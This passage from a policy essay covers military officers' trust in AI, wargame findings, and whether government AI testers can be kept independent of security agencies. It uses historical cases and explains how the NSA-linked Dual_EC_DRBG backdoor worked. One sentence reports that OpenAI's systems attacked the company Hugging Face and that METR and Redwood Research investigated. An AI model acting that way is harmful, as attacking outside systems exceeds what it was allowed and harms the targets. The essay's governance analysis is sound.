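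Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, whereas the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues reasonably count this as good calibration, but the cadets had only a sentence about the testing to judge by. If real officers respond in the same way, their caution will depend on whether the tests behind such a sentence were any good. Khlaaf and Myers West see this danger in capability tests that borrow the language of safety engineering.

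More senior officers have similar preferences. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, most aged 36 to 55. He described imaginary military AI systems that differed in nine ways and asked the officers how much they trusted each one. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), he reports that they trusted AI more when it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose, remained partly under human control and followed international rules. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for the least precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise.

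Lushenko had also expected officers to trust AI more if adversaries were using it, as they might if they were thinking about a race, but adversaries' use of AI was not among the main influences he found. The officers' preference for international rules is also encouraging, since it suggests that some military professionals would accept limits on AI. But officers who say they trust a regulated system more might still use an unregulated one.

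Lushenko reported earlier, in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), that officers may support using AI weapons they do not trust. Understanding a system's faults may therefore lower an officer's opinion of it without changing what the officer does.

Wargames come closer to measuring restraint, because the players must decide what to do. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academic security research. The participants formed 48 teams and advised an American president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan in which small Chinese vessels crowded around an American aircraft carrier.

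The game had two moves:

1. Each team decided when American forces could fire and how they could use a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly told teams that the weapon was more or less accurate, and that its crew was well or poorly trained.
2. The president used the weapon whatever the team had advised, and it misfired and killed Chinese crew members. Each team then chose a response, after learning either that China was escalating the crisis or that it wanted to preserve the status quo.

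China's behaviour had a significant effect on the teams' choices, but neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training did. In the two-player race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, volunteers likewise seemed to react more to their opponent than to how dangerous the technology was. If officials do the same in a real crisis, a tester's report that a system is unreliable may influence them less than news of what the rival has just done.

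Teams that began with aggressive choices nearly always made them again in the second move. About 65% of the teams that began by trying to calm the crisis also chose something aggressive in the second move. This suggests that a careful start can quickly give way after an accident. It doesn't mean that these teams' early caution was insincere, because they were responding to a disaster they hadn't chosen.

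The finding about accuracy has limits. The game had only about 12 teams in each combination of accuracy and training, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Players learned only how reliable one weapon was, much less than an institute would know after weeks of testing a model. They were also deciding what to do in an immediate crisis, whereas a government choosing how fast to develop AI has more time to think.

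Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models simulate the players, the newest of which was the now-old GPT-4o. Describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist rather than an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference, so models of that generation were poor substitutes for real officials.

A more direct test, which none of these experiments included, would give some teams of officials a full evaluation of an AI system, give others only a rival's latest results, and ask both groups how quickly to build or deploy their own system.

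## Can testing be kept apart from military advantage?

People who fear a race and people who hope for restraint often both assume that security agencies will end up controlling advanced AI. In early 2025 Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued that this was not inevitable and that people who predicted it were helping to bring it about.

### A self-fulfilling prophecy?

Leicht's commercial argument was that AI, unlike the atomic bomb, had private funding. Only a government would have built the bomb, because it had no private customers. AI companies could already sell their models to businesses and consumers, and investors were funding progress that a state would otherwise have to buy. A government takeover might scare off those investors and end the competition that kept the companies improving. Leicht also expected armies to gain less from general-purpose models than the economy would,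 because military operations need far more reliability than office work.

A takeover would also be politically difficult. It would cost a lot of public money and put officials in charge of private companies, and the technology executives and investors in President Trump's coalition wanted neither. Governments had left phones, computers and the internet mostly in private hands, although all three matter greatly to national security.

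Leicht thought several groups had reasons to predict a takeover anyway. Leading AI companies would gain protection from new competitors, who would struggle to meet the government's security requirements, and defence contractors wanted contracts. Safety advocates had noticed that Republicans were more willing to control a strategic technology than to regulate a commercial one. Once these groups treated a takeover as certain, others adjusted their plans to fit, which made it more likely. Leicht joked that one such adjustment was to rename the safety institute, as Britain had done a few weeks earlier.

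The events of 2026 have made much of this out of date. RUSI described the June executive order and the export controls on Anthropic's models as the clearest signs yet of the securitisation of frontier AI. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) likewise argues that advanced AI has gone from commercial software to something people view as a strategic national asset. By August 2026, Leicht himself had accepted in *Locked Down* that "this will happen". He pointed out that AI depends on large data centres and scarce chips, which a state can control much more easily than encryption software. Companies can also offer only partial reassurance, such as that there will "probably" be few ways around their models' safeguards, and security officials won't settle for that.

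Little in these events suggests that predictions caused them. Officials reacted to a model that was very good at hacking and to a warning from a company executive, and they would probably have done so even if nobody had written essays about a security takeover. Leicht's commercial argument has held up better, since the American government still buys its models from private companies and has not nationalised any of those companies.

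Leicht now wants some of the power that security agencies are gaining to go to civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators. He cites the US testing centre as a hopeful example because it nearly closed in 2025, but officials later came back to it for its skills. Governments have tried to keep technical experts independent before, with mixed results.

### Earlier attempts to keep experts independent

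NIST, the US testing centre's parent agency, once published a cryptography standard that the NSA had apparently sabotaged. The standard covered random number generators, the programs that produce the unpredictable numbers from which software makes secret keys. The two agencies wrote it together, and the NSA supplied a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which works roughly as follows:

1. The generator holds a secret number, r, and two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, which anyone can look up.
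2. It multiplies Q by r and releases most of the result as its "random" output.
3. It multiplies P by r and uses the result to make its next secret number.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can take the output, guess the small missing part to recover rQ, and multiply it by d to get rP. This reveals the generator's next secret number, and so everything it will produce from then on. To anyone who doesn't know d, the output looks almost random.

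*Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) is a NIST cryptographer's frank account of what went wrong at the agency. People pointed out the possible back door while the agencies were still drafting the standard. NIST added a method of choosing the points that would prove they hadn't been rigged, but apparently nobody ever used it. NIST relied on the NSA because it lacked its own experts in this kind of mathematics, and the editing committee ignored or played down outside warnings.

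In September 2013, news reports based on Edward Snowden's leaks indicated that the NSA had built a back door into the generator. The cr.yp.to blog (2014) counts 73 certificates that NIST issued for versions of the generator between July 2008 and March 2014. According to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014), the damage to users was probably limited because experts had long distrusted the generator and few people used it. The damage to NIST's reputation as a neutral scientific body was greater.

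NIST withdrew its support for the generator in April 2014. Three months later, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report from NIST's advisory Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, recommended that NIST hire more experts so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST (2016) adopted rules under which it publicly credits the NSA for any significant contribution and publishes the NSA's formal comments alongside everyone else's. But the law still required NIST to consult the NSA, and staff from the two agencies still met every month. Kelsey thought new procedures would mostly not be enough without more in-house expertise and a change of culture.

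NIST's civilian status did not protect it, because NIST couldn't check what the NSA gave it. The US testing centre could have the same problem if it had to rely on the NSA for tests or threat information. The public had some protection in the cryptography case because anyone could study the generator and refuse to use it. Outsiders can't do this with the tests under Executive Order 14409, because the tests are classified.

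Congress separated safety from weapons work more fully when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. From 1954 the commission was responsible for developing nuclear weapons, promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating the reactors it promoted. Critics accused it of going easy on an industry it wanted to succeed. A 1974 law abolished the commission and gave safety and licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and weapons and research to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

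The split has lasted for more than 50 years, and America's reactor inspectors do not design bombs. But many of the new commission's staff came from the old one, and the presidential inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that some of the old commission's promotional attitude still influenced the regulator. The regulator's independence also has limits. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson years before his term ended.

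The break-up kept safety experts out of weapons work, but that work continued elsewhere. The nuclear regulator can also get information without help from the armed forces, because a company must satisfy it before running a reactor. The American and British AI testers have no such power. If they gave up their security partners, they would still depend on companies' goodwill, and those companies might be less eager to help.

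Britain took the opposite approach to cyber defence. In 2016 it set up the NCSC inside GCHQ, combining the agency's defensive staff with several smaller bodies to give the public and businesses one source of open advice informed by GCHQ's intelligence. In 2019 the NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a flaw in older versions of Windows that could have let malicious software spread between computers by itself. GCHQ's hackers would presumably have found such a flaw valuable, so defenders inside a spy agency can get a serious flaw disclosed even when their colleagues have reason to keep it secret.

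But outsiders can't tell how often the defenders lose internal arguments, and GCHQ could move people between defence and attack without announcing it. The NCSC is therefore some evidence that a body inside a spy agency can keep a defensive mission and go on publishing, but much weaker evidence that its knowledge is used only for defence.

### The Pentagon's weapons testers

The Pentagon's weapons testers, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, have legal protections that the American and British AI testers lack. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, and the law requires an annual report that the public can read. Staff work inside the Pentagon and see classified information, but they don't answer to the officers who want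 to buy the weapons being tested.

In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists 89 authorised civilian posts that month, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) puts the starting figure at 126. The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025.

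Other losses may have mattered as much as the cut in staff. According to Warren's letter, which draws on the audit, the office lost the senior civilians whose rank had put it on a more equal footing with military leaders. Staff took on weapons outside their expertise and had less access to the secure rooms they needed for classified work. They also struggled for about two months to get test data held by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit contractor whose support Hegseth had ended. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. Eight months later, Warren and her co-signatory, Representative Donald Norcross, wrote that this still wasn't happening.

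On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The reports were never classified, and foreign intelligence agencies have had years to copy them, though AI does make it easier to combine scattered facts. On 17 August the watchdog group POGO could still open the files at their old addresses. It believes the removal broke two laws, one requiring an unclassified report and the other requiring the Pentagon to post such reports online.

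Although the legal protections did not prevent the cuts or keep the reports easy to find, they kept the office open and allowed members of Congress to accuse the Pentagon of breaking specific laws. Officials who stopped the US testing centre from publishing faced no comparable accusation.

The case also suggests that independence from the people who want a product matters more for testers than distance from the armed forces. For decades, Pentagon testers have helped restrain military purchases by reporting that weapons didn't work. An AI institute could do the same for military AI if the officials buying the systems couldn't control the test results.

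### Six safeguards

Several legal and practical measures might keep AI testing apart from military advantage. The table shows which of the four outcomes that people call "capture" each measure would prevent if it worked as intended.

| Safeguard | Narrower mission | Secret findings | Use for attack or military advantage | Faster national AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission fixed in law | Yes | No | If the law forbids it | If the law forbids testers to help |
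| Duty to publish | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Civilian home | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Limits on pre-release access | No | No | For borrowed models | For borrowed models |
| Staff terms | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Joint testing by several governments | Partly | Partly | No | No |

None of these measures would stop a government from starting a national AGI project, since it could hire AI companies without involving the testers.

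**A mission fixed in law** would stop ministers from quietly dropping a subject such as chemical weapons. The law could also forbid testers from supporting offensive operations or helping to build a state's own frontier model. A bare instruction to serve "national security" could permit almost any military work. Even a well-written law can fail if an office keeps its mission but loses the people who carried it out, as happened to the Pentagon's testers.

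Congress is considering several bills on who should oversee AI. Mailyn Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, compare three:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give authority to the Commerce Department and independent auditors.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the secretary of homeland security slow or halt frontier models.
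- A bill from Senator John Kennedy would require developers to install an emergency switch and would leave it in private hands. The Senate blocked it in September 2026.

The FRONTIER Act would do most to keep oversight out of the security agencies, which would help prevent a narrower, purely military mission. Its auditors would be outside government, making it harder for officials to suppress a result. But the Commerce Department also imposed the export controls on Anthropic and houses the silenced testing centre, so a civilian department can act as abruptly as a military one.

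The other two bills deal with emergencies. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary restrain a company, but the secretary would be unlikely to halt a project the president wanted. The switch in Kennedy's bill might be a real check on military use if developers could turn off the models that agencies were running, but it would then conflict with the June memorandum's rule against letting companies do so. Neither bill would do much to prevent secrecy or a narrower mission for the testers.

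Leicht considers the FRONTIER Act the best idea in the current Congress and wants lawmakers to pass something soon, even if imperfect. He worries that a law written after a disaster would give the executive more power, as the Patriot Act did after the attacks of September 2001. But a hurried law could be vague on the most important questions here, such as what agencies may do with the models they test.

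**A duty to publish** would address secrecy directly. A law could require an unclassified report on every evaluation by a set date, while letting testers withhold the questions and any dangerous details. The reports would also make it easier to notice if the testers' mission narrowed, because some subjects would be missing. Officials could still abuse the exceptions, since the Pentagon's argument that adversaries might use AI to combine harmless facts could justify withholding almost any report. Requiring testers to give copies to Congress and outside libraries would make past reports harder to remove. Publication would do little to prevent military use, because a published evaluation wouldn't show who else had received the results.

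**Putting the testers in a civilian agency** means that no general or spy chief can give them orders. This makes it harder to redirect their work, but security agencies can still ask for their help, and officials can bypass the civilian agency, as they did in the June order. Dual_EC_DRBG shows that a civilian agency with too little expertise may end up doing a security agency's work without knowing it.

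Leicht would put some of the testing outside government. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, examined what had gone wrong when OpenAI's systems attacked the company Hugging Face. He argues that if such groups became better at evaluation than the NSA, officials could no longer claim that only the NSA was competent to do it. But outside evaluators need funding and companies' permission to test their systems, so they could end up depending on the companies as much as a government institute depends on ministers.

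The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes to the system that Executive Order 14409 set up. The federation objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and applies it, with no outside body to catch its mistakes. The first change would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, are run by nonprofits or universities for a government sponsor. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't take money from AI developers. Officials with clearances would still make the final decision, much as they do when approving cloud services for government use.

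These centres are independent of the AI companies but not of the security establishment. The NSA sponsors one of the four the federation names, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Such a centre might well spot a badly designed test, but it would be less likely to object if the NSA kept a tested model for its own operations. A sponsor can also end the arrangement, as Hegseth did when he cut off another part of the same institute from the weapons testers. The proposal would therefore make the tests more accurate but would not prevent military use or secrecy.

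The second proposal would have NIST publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who receive a model before its general release. The system currently has no published criteria. Publishing them would reduce secrecy about who gets early access and make it harder to favour a defence contractor over a hospital network. It wouldn't restrict the government's own use, because agencies receive the model before the partners do.

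**Limits on pre-release access** are the most direct protection against a government using a model lent for testing to attack a foreign network. An agreement could allow testing only, require the government to log every use and delete its copy afterwards, and bar anyone who plans or conducts cyber operations from using the model. The unpublished American scheme reportedly already includes logs. The company could enforce the terms by refusing to lend the government its next model.

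A secret breach of these terms would be hard to detect, though, especially if the model ran on classified government computers. A government that can impose export controls may also be able to make a company accept weaker terms. And the NSA can avoid any limit on borrowed models by buying access, as it apparently has with Mythos. Strict terms would do more to protect the testers' reputation than to keep AI from the military, but they are still worth having because companies that trust testers not to pass the model on may give them fuller access.

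**Staff terms** could give testers the right to refuse a transfer to offensive work, and could bar visiting NSA staff from taking test tools back with them. Leicht also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, including people on joint projects between AI companies and the armed forces. That protection could help expose findings that were wrongly kept secret.

Rules can't do much to stop testers who want to move to military work. A tester who believes the country is in a race may be happy to join an offensive unit, and an agency can offer a better job. A long waiting period before such a move would make the institute less attractive to the specialists it finds hardest to hire. Rules also can't make visiting staff forget what they have learned. A whistleblower whose evidence is all classified will usually have to report it to cleared officials or members of Congress, who may do nothing.

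Joint testing by several governments would make it harder for any one of them to narrow the work or suppress the results. If American officials stopped publishing, British or Japanese testers could continue. Each government would also see what its partners were measuring, which might ease suspicions that a "safety" test was really a weapons trial.

The weakness of joint testing is that it depends on access to new models, which the White House interrupted for Britain in September. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it is still unsettled whether the unpublished access scheme forbids sharing models with foreign governments. Joint testing is also a poor guard against military use when the partners are allies. Britain and the United States share intelligence and have many of the same rivals, so British testers might not object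 if the NSA found a joint result useful. China would have more reason to object, but no American government is likely to share an unreleased model with it.

### What testers lose by keeping their distance

Testers without security clearances can miss what matters most about a threat. A biologist may not know which step real weapons programmes failed at, and could spend months measuring how much a model helps with an easy one. Cyber testers may build a test network very unlike the ones foreign hackers attack. Their results could make a dangerous model look safe or a harmless one look alarming.

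Testers who keep away from the security agencies to avoid serving a race also lose influence. Leicht expects classification to reinforce itself, because once the important facts are secret, intelligence agencies can argue that only they have the knowledge and the secure buildings to make decisions about AI. Outsiders who disagree can't see the evidence, a problem the Pentagon's weapons testers had when they lost access to secure rooms. By staying away, AI testers may therefore leave the agencies to test AI by themselves, with nobody involved whose job is safety.

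For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests that governments pair their AI institutes with national security agencies. The agencies would supply classified data and practical experience to help design the tests. The institutes would act as "trusted intermediaries", turning secret findings into advice that regulators and other countries could use without learning the dangerous details.

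The same paper shows how much the choice of experts can matter. Two American reports on AI and biological weapons both found that AI could not yet create such a weapon without considerable human expertise. But the RAND Corporation, which looked at general language models, was much more worried than the National Academies of Sciences, which looked mainly at specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological parts. A government that read only one of the reports could easily do too much or too little.

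Özcan and colleagues also describe a way to get expert advice without involving intelligence agencies. The body that enforces the chemical weapons treaty has a scientific board that regularly reviews advances in chemistry, and an AI institute could set up a similar board. Its members would know the published science, but not what intelligence agencies had learned about a particular terrorist group. They could better answer general questions about what a model helps people do than questions about who is trying to use it.

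Pairing would solve the testers' knowledge problem, but Özcan and colleagues describe only what the agencies would give the institutes, not what they could take in return. A government could set that limit itself by letting agencies send threat information and receive written findings, while keeping the borrowed models, attack tools and test networks at the institute. The agencies would still learn what each model could do, and a skilled hacker could use that knowledge. But an inspector can count copies of a model and read its usage logs, which is far easier than finding out what someone remembers from a meeting. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office is an outside body that already has the clearances to do this, although it would need more money and technical staff.
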